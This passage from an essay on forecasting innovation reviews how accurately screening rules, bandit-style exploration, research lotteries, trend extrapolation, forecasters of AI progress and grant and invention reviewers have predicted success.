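- *Take-the-best* looks at profitability alone. It accepts the project if the rating is good and rejects it if the rating is poor, and moves on to the next criterion only if the rating is neutral or missing.
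- *Tallying* gives two points for each "very good", one for each "good" and minus one for each "poor", and accepts any project with a positive total.
- *Elimination-by-aspect* checks the four most important criteria against minimum standards and turns down projects that miss them.

For comparison they fitted logistic regressions, statistical models that give each criterion its own weight.

| Method | Successes accepted (of 21) | Failures turned down (of 31) | Correct (of 52) |
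|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Tallying | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Elimination-by-aspect | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Regression, one criterion | 16 | 23 | 39 |
| Regression, four criteria | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| Regression, seven criteria | 15 | 27 | 42 |

Tallying came within three projects of the best regression. Jetter and Albar conclude that managers' quick judgments may be good enough for an initial screening. They also see a "less is more" effect because four criteria did better than seven, but the difference was one project out of 52.

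The main weakness is that Jetter and Albar decided which projects had succeeded themselves, according to what seemed plausible given the ratings, and chose at random where the ratings pointed both ways. Tallying, which adds up good ratings, will naturally agree with outcomes based on the same ratings. Jetter and Albar reply that any bias in the data applies equally to all the methods, but it probably favours tallying, the rule most like their own way of judging. The regressions had a different advantage, because they were tested on the same projects used to set their weights. The seven-criterion version counts an attractive market against a project, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise.

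Take-the-best made the fewest correct calls, 29, compared with 31 for rejecting everything. But it accepted two more successes and 13 more failures than tallying did, so it is the better of the two rules whenever a success earns more than six and a half times what a failure costs, as it easily might in publishing or venture capital.

### Thompson sampling

Most funders choose repeatedly and learn from the results. If they always back the approach with the best record, they may never discover that a neglected one is better, but continually trying new approaches wastes money on bad ones. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payout rates.

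*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is one of the simplest good solutions. The chooser tries each option with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. In practice this takes four steps:

1. For each option, write down how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far.
2. Draw one success rate at random from each of these distributions.
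3. Try the option with the highest draw.
4. Update that option's distribution with the result, and start again.

Suppose a funder has tried one approach ten times, with three successes, and has never tried another. Before any results, the funder considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for both. To choose between them, the funder randomly draws a possible success rate for each approach, weighted by how likely each rate is given the results so far, and picks the approach with the higher draw. Draws for the familiar approach average (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or one third. For the untried approach, every rate is still equally likely, so its draw exceeds a given number *x* with probability 1 − *x*. Averaged over the draws for the familiar approach, this probability is 1 − ⅓, so the funder chooses the untried approach two times in three.

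If the new approach then fails once, the chance of choosing it again drops to 46%. It falls to 33% after two failures, 14% after five and less than 5% after ten. It never reaches zero, so an approach that was merely unlucky is eventually tried again. If the first trial succeeds instead, the chance rises to 87%.

The two-in-three figure depends on the generous assumption that the untried approach is as likely to have a 90% success rate as a 10% one. A funder who knows that new approaches of this kind succeed about one time in ten would start with a lower expectation. With one reasonable choice of starting distribution, the chance of trying the new approach first falls from 67% to 7%. Forecasting therefore still matters in Thompson sampling, because base rates and expert opinions inform the starting distribution, and better ones reduce wasted trials.

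The essayist Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, uses the method as a model of start-ups and research funding. He argues that people can often foresee that a technology will succeed but not when, so a good idea may fail many times before conditions are right. Many founders try a new idea. After they fail, most people dismiss it, but every few years someone tries again and occasionally succeeds. Although no one runs the algorithm, overconfident founders provide its random exploration by starting companies that look like bad bets. This may be irrational for the founders, since failure can ruin them and most of the benefit of success goes to customers. Society still gains, because repeated attempts test whether conditions have become right.

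Gwern uses the analogy to suggest that a venture capital firm could keep a list of attractive ideas that have failed and back new attempts after 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years, or each time the cost of computing falls tenfold. The widening gaps limit the losses on bad ideas. He also favours giving some research grants by lottery, so that proposals reviewers dislike have some chance of funding.

Gwern acknowledges that the basic method needs two changes to fit real innovation. First, because success rates change over time, the method should gradually give old failures less weight and never stop exploring. Online grocery delivery, for example, may fail in one decade and work in the next because customers have acquired smartphones. Second, the chooser has to draw a whole plan and follow it to the end, because a funder who redrew the odds every month would abandon each long project before learning whether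 it worked. Gwern sees something similar at DARPA, the American military research agency, whose managers commit to projects that divide reviewers.

It is unclear whether founders as a group explore at close to the right rate. Thompson sampling updates after each result, but founders often start before earlier attempts have finished. Gwern himself suspects that so many green-energy start-ups failed at around the same time that the later ones taught investors little. The analogy shows that repeated failure can be part of a sensible strategy, but it cannot establish that any particular tenth attempt is sensible.

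### Funding research by lottery

In *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019), the philosopher Shahar Avin used a simulation to examine the case for funding research by lottery. Research projects are points on a landscape, and the height of each point is the project's scientific importance. Funded scientists explore nearby points and move uphill. Their discoveries also change the landscape, since a result is worth less the second time it is found and can open up new questions elsewhere. Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund, including a lottery and a form of peer review in which reviewers pick the most important project they can see. Reviewers can see only projects close to what scientists have already explored.

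Funding with a random component did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes, though the size of the landscape affected the result. The lottery has an advantage because Avin's reviewers judge familiar projects well but cannot choose a high peak in unexplored territory, which a lottery sometimes does. In the selection formula, the reviewers have a high r on a small part of the pool. If real reviewers can recognise promise in unfamiliar work even roughly, the lottery loses much of its advantage.

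The model's landscape is invented, which leaves it open to criticism. In *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities* (2019), Audrey Harnagel rebuilt the model with data on real publications and on the accuracy of real peer review. On a changing landscape, lotteries did about as well as perfect selection. This supports Avin's conclusion, though the result still depends on how the simulated landscape changes. Arend (2022) concludes that another family of landscape models, popular in innovation research, should complement traditional research methods, not replace them. Some funders have run real lotteries.

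### When progress towards the goal misleads

Avin's reviewers fail because they cannot see far enough, but a score can also mislead by favouring the wrong direction. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, shows this with simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The usual method is to take the robots that finish nearest the exit and copy their control programs with small changes. This fails in a deceptive maze, because some dead ends lie close to the exit and the true route first leads away from it.

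Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit and breeds the robots that finish farthest from where earlier robots finished. Once robots have filled the dead ends, later ones can only do something new by going elsewhere, and eventually one reaches the exit. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, selection for closeness to the exit in 3, and random selection in 4. The advantage therefore came from systematically looking for new behaviour, not from randomness.

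This means r can be negative for people who screen ideas. If the ideas that look closest to the goal are mostly dead ends, backing the top-scored one is worse than picking at random, and the selection formula gives a loss. But novelty search succeeded partly because the maze had walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could always do something new by wandering farther away, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 40 runs, compared with 2 for the usual method. Most fields of invention have no such boundary. The simulation also made tens of thousands of attempts and recognised the exit immediately. A drug company can afford far fewer attempts and may need years to learn whether one has worked.

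### Choosing experiments at random

Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which experiment to run next. The usual advice is to let theory guide the choice, for example by trying to refute the leading theory or by testing two rival theories where their predictions differ. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, a talk on joint work with Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman, Dubova presents a simulation in which choosing experiments at random did better.

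The simulated scientists study a "ground truth", a space with 20 or 100 dimensions that contains clusters of possible observations. Each experiment reveals one point. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that must compress the observations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The scientists share their data and theories. Some look for observations that confirm their theory, and some for observations that refute it. Others look for observations on which their colleagues disagree, or for those that differ most from earlier ones, and some choose at random. After a group had collected 300 observations, Dubova measured how well its theories fitted the group's own data and a fresh sample from the whole space.

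Over 11,372 runs, random choice produced the theories that fitted the whole space best. Scientists guided by theory did better on their own data because they had collected a narrow set of observations that was easy to explain, so they would have thought they were succeeding. Giving them a head start of up to 100 random observations did not change the ranking. The full study appeared in February 2026. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova cautions that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

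In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, tested the idea in a more realistic setting. They replaced the clusters with four established psychological models, including one of how people choose between gambles, and the neural networks with ordinary logistic regression. They compared four other strategies with random choice on each model, making 16 comparisons. Random choice was better in eight and no different in seven. Trying to refute the current theory did better than random choice only on the gambles model, where it cut the error by about 2%. It raised the error by about a quarter on two of the other models.

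Musslick and colleagues also think narrow sampling explains the failures, but one of their statistics doesn't support this. They report a correlation of 0.51 between a strategy's final error and the variance of the data it collected. Taken at face value, this means more varied data went with larger errors. The correlation is probably positive because they pooled four models whose errors differ greatly in size.

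In both simulations, the definition of success favours random choice, because a theory scores well if it is accurate on average over the whole space, and a random sample is a good guide to an average. But an innovator usually wants a theory that leads to a good option, even if it is less accurate about the others. A chemist looking for a drug, for example, only needs a theory that leads to a compound that works. A commenter on a blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2022), *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, made this objection, saying that science aims at useful accuracy even at the expense of some useless accuracy. Theories can do better when the aim is to find good options. In a simulation by Singell (2025), decision makers who held a theory of cause and effect found more successful business strategies than those who had only learned which choices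 and results tend to go together.

Hullman raises the more basic problem that a researcher must define the set of possible experiments before choosing from it at random, and that takes a theory about what matters. Dubova replied in the comments that nobody can carry out perfect refutation either. Both points seem right, and they leave room for a modest version of random choice. Another commenter recalled a dispute among economists over whether a standard theory predicts how people play games. Each side kept finding support for its view because it picked games that suited that view, which led to the idea of testing the theory on randomly selected games.

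Copying successful colleagues can widen the gap between how well a theory seems to work and how well it does work. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 further simulations in which simulated scientists could borrow parts of one another's theories. The simulations varied how strongly the scientists preferred the theories that seemed to work best. With a stronger preference, they discarded poor theories efficiently, but they explored fewer alternatives and missed better ones. The gap also grew, especially on complex problems. When the scientists adjusted their copying to maximise apparent success, real success fell.

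Copying is not always harmful. *Timing Technology* describes research on eToro, a trading site where users can copy one another's strategies. Most users copied popular strategies and a few tried unpopular ones, and the group moved towards better strategies. Profits are at least a direct measure of what traders want, whereas Louis and Dubova's scientists could judge a theory only by the data they had already collected. Their copying was therefore guided by a score only weakly related to the truth.

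### Acting without a forecast

Entrepreneurs can sometimes avoid choosing a goal in advance. In 2001 the management scholar Saras Sarasvathy called this approach *effectuation*. People start from the means they have, such as their skills and contacts, and let the goal emerge. In the opposite approach, *causation*, they start from a goal and look for the means to reach it. A cook using causation chooses a recipe and buys the ingredients, while one using effectuation makes something from what is already in the cupboard. Causation needs a forecast, because the cook must know that somebody will want the dish.

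Welter and Kim (2017), in *Effectuation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, simulated entrepreneurs to compare effectuation with an approach based on prediction. Effectuation did better unless the entrepreneurs could predict the future correctly more than 75% of the time. Supporters had recommended effectuation mainly for Knightian uncertainty, but it also did better under risk. Welter and Kim conclude that it suits any situation in which prediction is hard.

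A threshold like this depends on how much a wrong forecast costs. Suppose, in a much simpler model than theirs, that a planner earns 100 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a flexible entrepreneur always earns 75. Planning then earns more on average only if forecasts are right more than 75% of the time. If constantly changing direction cuts the flexible entrepreneur's earnings to 50, the threshold falls to 50%. It also falls if the planner still earns something when the forecast is wrong.

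The 75% figure also doesn't translate directly into a standard for real forecasters. If being right means picking the better of two ideas, 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, far above the 0.42 of structured job interviews. If it means saying whether an idea will succeed, 75% may be trivially easy to reach, since anyone who rejects every unsolicited manuscript is right more than 99% of the time.

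In a rival simulation, *Prediction and control*, Mauer, Wuebker and colleagues (2018) varied how unpredictable the environment was, how clear the entrepreneur's goals were and how easily the entrepreneur could tell which information mattered. They found that which approach worked better depended on the environment in a more complicated way than earlier work had suggested.

Both simulations compare pure strategies, which real founders rarely follow. *Understanding dynamics of strategic decision-making*, an analysis of 385 decisions in nine technology ventures, found that founders combined the two approaches and shifted their emphasis back and forth between them. For example, a founder might start with the skills and contacts at hand, then begin to forecast sales once there are some orders to base a forecast on.

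## Records of past technology forecasts

Simulations assume a level of forecast accuracy. Researchers measure actual accuracy by comparing old predictions with what happened. The results depend heavily on whether they check if a technology arrived, when it arrived or who made money from it.

### The Media Lab

In 1988 the writer Stewart Brand published a book about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describing its projects and the future its researchers expected. Gwern reread it about thirty years later for *Timing Technology* and found the predictions remarkably accurate. Much of what the book describes, from broadband to pocket-sized computers, was common by then.

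The predicted dates were less accurate and often off by years. Brand's book repeatedly describes something like the smartphone, which took off only in the mid-2000s. Even Eric Jackson, who watched the market closely, got the timing wrong. In a 2013 interview about Apple, he recalled that he had expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed "over and over again" before they suddenly did. The profits went mainly to Apple and Google. General Magic, a company with almost the same vision in 1989, missed out, and so did Nokia, which had dominated mobile phones. Gwern was struck by how few future millionaires appear in the book.

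This case shows that people can foresee a technology decades ahead and still not profit from it, but not how often that happens. Gwern does not list the book's predictions and count the misses. He also chose the book knowing how things had turned out. A 1988 book about a laboratory that bet on technologies nobody now uses would find few readers today, which is *survivorship bias*. And a reader who knows smartphones easily recognises them in a loose description from 1988, which is *hindsight bias*. Stories about visionaries are open to the same two biases that Gwern warns of in stories about start-ups. Google, for example, now looks like a certain success, but its founders tried to sell it several times and took four years to find a profitable business model.

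One of Gwern's examples also counts against his view that the right moment is almost impossible to hit. Palmer Luckey, who sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook in 2014, said that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. If Luckey is right, the opportunity stayed open for years, and a founder who checked regularly could have taken it.

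### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

A fairer test is to have outsiders judge every forecast on a complete list. Richard Albright did this in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using the 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had named in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* as very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades.

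*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed evaluation. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

It is hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same list. But Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. They might have meant something weaker than a 90–95% success rate, but Muehlhauser found further evidence of their confidence in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They suggested even odds for those, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%. They should therefore have given the 100 forecasts on the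 main list better chances than that.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions report higher scores. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, lists scores of about 67% for its author, his colleagues and another futurist, and 78% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These forecasters may have made easier predictions than Kahn and Wiener, but they also had a reason to interpret vague ones in their own favor.

Vague wording is a problem for outside judges too. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Judges could call that right or wrong depending on how they define "reliable". A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is precise enough to judge. Other precise forecasts can't be checked because nobody kept the necessary data.

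Studies that score large numbers of past forecasts leave many out because they can't be verified. A team working for the US Department of Defense began with 310 verified technology forecasts, then extended the project in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the extension drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and the team verified 1,055 of them. The results apply only to forecasts clear enough to check, which may be more or less accurate than the rest.

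*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the team's first results. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones, even though the rule gives longer forecasts a wider margin.

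A later evaluation of long-range forecasts was far more favorable. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five works written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were half right. The average score was 0.76.

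| Scoring | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Panel rated it good and fulfilled | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Existed anywhere by 2020 | 0.76 on average |

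Much of the gap between 14% and 0.76 probably comes from different definitions of success. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted laser-guided tank shells for 2020, and the first ones appeared in 2005. The forecast fails under the 30% rule, because the shells had to appear within seven and a half years of 2020. Kott and Perconti would count it as entirely correct, because they asked whether a working system, even a tested prototype, existed in any country by 2020. Their score mostly measures whether people can foresee what is possible, while the 30% rule also tests timing.

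Their score has two other weaknesses. Some of the predictions contradict each other: one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. Including both sides makes it more likely that something on the list is right. The score also leaves out important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, although an army can suffer more from a weapon nobody predicted than from a predicted one that never arrived. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation.

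### What makes a forecast more accurate

Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as projecting a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts overall. Expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. They conclude that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

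Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with forecasts at least ten years ahead, including some about population, energy and the economy. She and her colleagues verified 435 of the 769 forecasts. Trend analysis again did better than expert opinion. Beyond ten years, a longer horizon made no measurable difference.

The advantage of trend methods may come partly from the subjects people apply them to. A forecaster can project a trend only where there is a record of steady change, and such subjects are probably easier to predict by any method. To find out whether trend methods are themselves more accurate, researchers would have to compare them with other methods on the same questions.

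In both scorings, events came early about as often as they came late. This seems to contradict the blog post *Futurism's Track Record*, which reports an impression from reading many old predictions that futurists judge feasibility well but are often too optimistic about dates. The two can be reconciled because Mullins measured timing errors as the gap between the predicted and actual dates, which leaves out events that have yet to happen. Human hibernation, predicted for 2000, would therefore count as a failure but not as a late arrival. If many predicted events still haven't happened, the forecasters were more optimistic than the balance of early and late arrivals suggests.

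None of these scorings tested whether forecasters could name the winning company or design.

Computing has been the easiest field to predict. About 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to trends already under way in 1967, when computing power was growing steadily and its cost was steadily falling. In the military list, technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87, while those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, scored 0.65.

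### Extrapolating a trend

The best-known such trend is *Moore's law*, the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the law is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *Wright's law*, from 1936, instead links cost to experience, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings bring it down to about half.

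Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the general form of Moore's law on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five annual changes and projected it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared these projections with the real figures, which gave them 6,391 forecast errors.

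Their model assumes that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and that later years don't cancel the shock. A forecast can then go wrong for two reasons. First, new shocks accumulate. If one year's shock has variance *K*², then τ years of independent shocks have variance *K*²τ. Second, the forecaster has only estimated the trend. An average of *m* past changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies this average by τ years, so the variance it adds is *K*²τ²/*m*. Together:

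expected squared error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The table gives the typical size of the error as a multiple of *K*, the typical shock in one year.

| Years ahead (τ) | Trend from 5 changes | Trend from 33 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the larger errors by assuming that shocks persist, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Forecasts based on longer records were also more accurate, as the formula implies.

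They applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by about 0.10 a year, with a typical shock of 0.15, over 33 annual changes. A projection to 2030 works as follows:

1. Over 17 years the trend lowers the logarithm of the price by 1.7. This multiplies the price by 0.18, giving a central forecast of about $0.15.
2. The bracket in the error formula is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. Allowing for persistent shocks raises it to about 47.
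3. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.15 × √47, or about 1.03.
4. Two standard deviations correspond to multiplying or dividing the price by nearly 8. The 95% range is therefore about $0.02 to $1.18.

The top of this range is about 60 times the bottom, so the forecast is of little use to a company setting its prices for 2030. But it gives only a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to back solar power.

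The test probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. An investor choosing between nuclear and solar power in 1960 could not have known which one to drop. Technologies that failed early are also unlikely to have left a long record of prices. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were unreliable too, and for several decades were too low by a factor of about three.

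Wright's law gives much the same forecasts as Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. This is expected if production grows at a steady rate, because the two laws then predict the same prices. The choice between them still matters to a government considering subsidies. If Wright's law describes the cause, buying more solar panels makes them cheaper sooner, whereas under Moore's law the price would have fallen anyway.

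### Why totals are easier to forecast than inventions

A steady trend can come from unpredictable work. Suppose 100 teams are trying to make solar panels cheaper, each has a 10% chance of success this year, and each success cuts the cost by 1%. The expected number of successes is 10, with a standard deviation of 3 if the teams succeed or fail independently. The cost will very likely fall by 4% to 15%, although nobody can say which teams will succeed or what they will discover. *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) compares this to air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law.

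Forecasting the total works only if it consists of many contributions of similar size that don't all fail together. If one breakthrough would bring most of the savings, forecasting the total is as hard as forecasting that breakthrough. Publishers face this problem because a few titles earn most of their profit. A shortage of a shared material could also hold back all 100 teams.

Even a predictable trend may consist of jumps whose timing is hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied such jumps in 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as a memory chip's speed, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as an advance. Among 29 capabilities they examined closely, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted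 a single observed year.

They then tried to predict whether each of 204 capabilities would advance in a given year. One model used only four facts about the capability's past, such as its recent progress and the time since its last advance. The other added 20 indicators of the wider market, including competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models on earlier years and tested them on that year, which produced 2,393 predictions per model. The capability advanced in 262 of these cases, or 10.9%.

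The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years, judged by how well each model gave higher ranks to the capabilities that advanced than to those that did not. They also made the model overconfident. Capabilities that it gave a 30% to 40% chance of advancing did so only 10% of the time.

The simpler model wasn't good either. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The simpler model scored 0.0980 and the larger one 0.1048. Someone who gave every capability a 10.9% chance every year would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than both, though nobody could have known that exact rate beforehand.

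The larger model may have done worse because it had too little data for 24 variables. In the earliest test it was trained on as few as 55 cases, so it could easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns. A different type of model had the same problem. M'Hamdi and Jeong also had no data on prices or sales, which might show where customers want better performance. Their result is therefore evidence against the indicators they tested, but others might still help.

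### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts about AI avoid many of the older records' faults because the organisers fixed precise questions in advance and asked for numbers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers that 169 people gave to 38 questions in 2022. Some were experts in the subject and others were *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

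Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models later reached on three tests, and the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. These four mistakes are not independent, because better language models produced all four results. But the forecasters expected more progress in climate technology than occurred, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

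A survey that opened in late 2024 asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
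| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on two of the five tests, were too optimistic on one and too cautious on two. Their mathematics forecast was nearly perfect partly because some of them answered after a relevant result came out. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on the mathematics test while the survey was still open. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the result.

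Respondents underestimated revenue the most, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, their forecasts would have reached at most about $19 billion.

These forecasters were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That half tended to predict higher test scores than the other half did, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

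## Follow-up studies of experts who judged new ideas

An investor can use the trend in solar prices to predict that panels will get cheaper, but not to choose between two solar start-ups. To find out how well experts make such choices, researchers need judgments recorded in advance and must then trace what became of the ideas. A research agency, an advice service for inventors and a few investors have kept such records. Most judges see results only for the ideas they approved, and this range restriction makes part of their skill impossible to see in the results. A good rating can also bring an idea money or encouragement, which helps make the prediction come true.

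### Research grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research, has the largest record of expert judgments. Up to three scientists on a committee read each application. The committee drops 40 to 50% of applications without discussing them, and all its members score the rest. The NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

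In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 project grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations those papers had received by 2013. A grant that reviewers had scored one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) had 19% fewer citations on average.

Reviewers could have produced this result just by favouring famous applicants. To test this, Li and Agha first compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and found a gap of 19.6%. When they also adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution, the gap shrank to 14.8%. About three quarters of it remained, so the reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. This is some evidence against funding people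 without considering their projects, a policy that the model of Sinatra and colleagues might seem to support.

Scores best predicted exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the most cited 5% of their year, and 22% fewer in the most cited 0.1%. But among funded grants, a worse score did not predict more rarely cited papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and came to almost the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse, and some of its institutes stop at around 10. Within this group, the score explained 0.78% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. In a random pair with one grant from the more cited half and one from the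 less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score 54% of the time. Only grants with scores of 2 or better had clearly more citations than the rest, and 17% of the grants with a score of 0 had no citations.

Both results can be right because they describe the same relationship in different ways. Fang and colleagues found that a grant received 9.6 fewer citations on average for each percentile point its score worsened. A ten-point difference therefore means about 96 citations, a third of the average grant's 291. But citations vary among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 600. An agency that awards thousands of grants gains a good deal from an average difference of 96, while a reviewer comparing two proposals would hardly notice it. By the selection formula, funding the best-scored of ten applications in this range instead of a random one yields about 80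 more citations (0.09 × 1.54 × 600).

Range restriction also lowers the correlation of 0.09. Scores in this group have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with about 29 for all applications, whose percentiles run from 0 to 100. The standard correction raises the correlation to about 0.41. That is too high, because the correction assumes that citations keep falling by 9.6 per point, which would leave the average grant with none by about the 40th percentile. The true correlation for all applications probably lies between the two figures. Nobody can measure it, because unfunded proposals produce no grant-supported papers.

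The few badly scored grants that the NIH did fund are a poor guide to how the many rejected applications with similar scores would have done. About 1% of Li and Agha's grants had scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores suggested. But officials had made rare exceptions for them, presumably because they saw strengths that the committee had missed.

Fang and colleagues also suspect that some of the correlation is spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became stricter, so more recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoid this problem by comparing grants within a single year, but the 0.09 figure is not adjusted for it and may be slightly too high. Citations are also an imperfect test of reviewers, because the scientists who review proposals and those who later cite the papers belong to the same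 field and may share its fashions.

Scores carry little information for NIH applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, so Fang and colleagues suggest that the agency choose among the top 20% by lot or according to its priorities. Li and Agha's results suggest that this would give up a small average gain, which the agency would have to weigh against the time reviewers would save by not making fine distinctions.

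### Inventions

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, offers a rare chance to follow ideas that experts advised against. In 1995, its analysts charged about US$185 to assess an inventor's idea and recommend whether to continue. They rated the idea on 37 points, such as expected profitability and the risk of technical failure, then used intuitive judgment to give it an overall grade from A to E. The process took five to seven hours and ended in a meeting where colleagues criticised the assessment. Because the centre had no money to invest, inventors could go ahead whatever it recommended.

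In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) used telephone surveys to find out which ideas had ever been sold.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, needs more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
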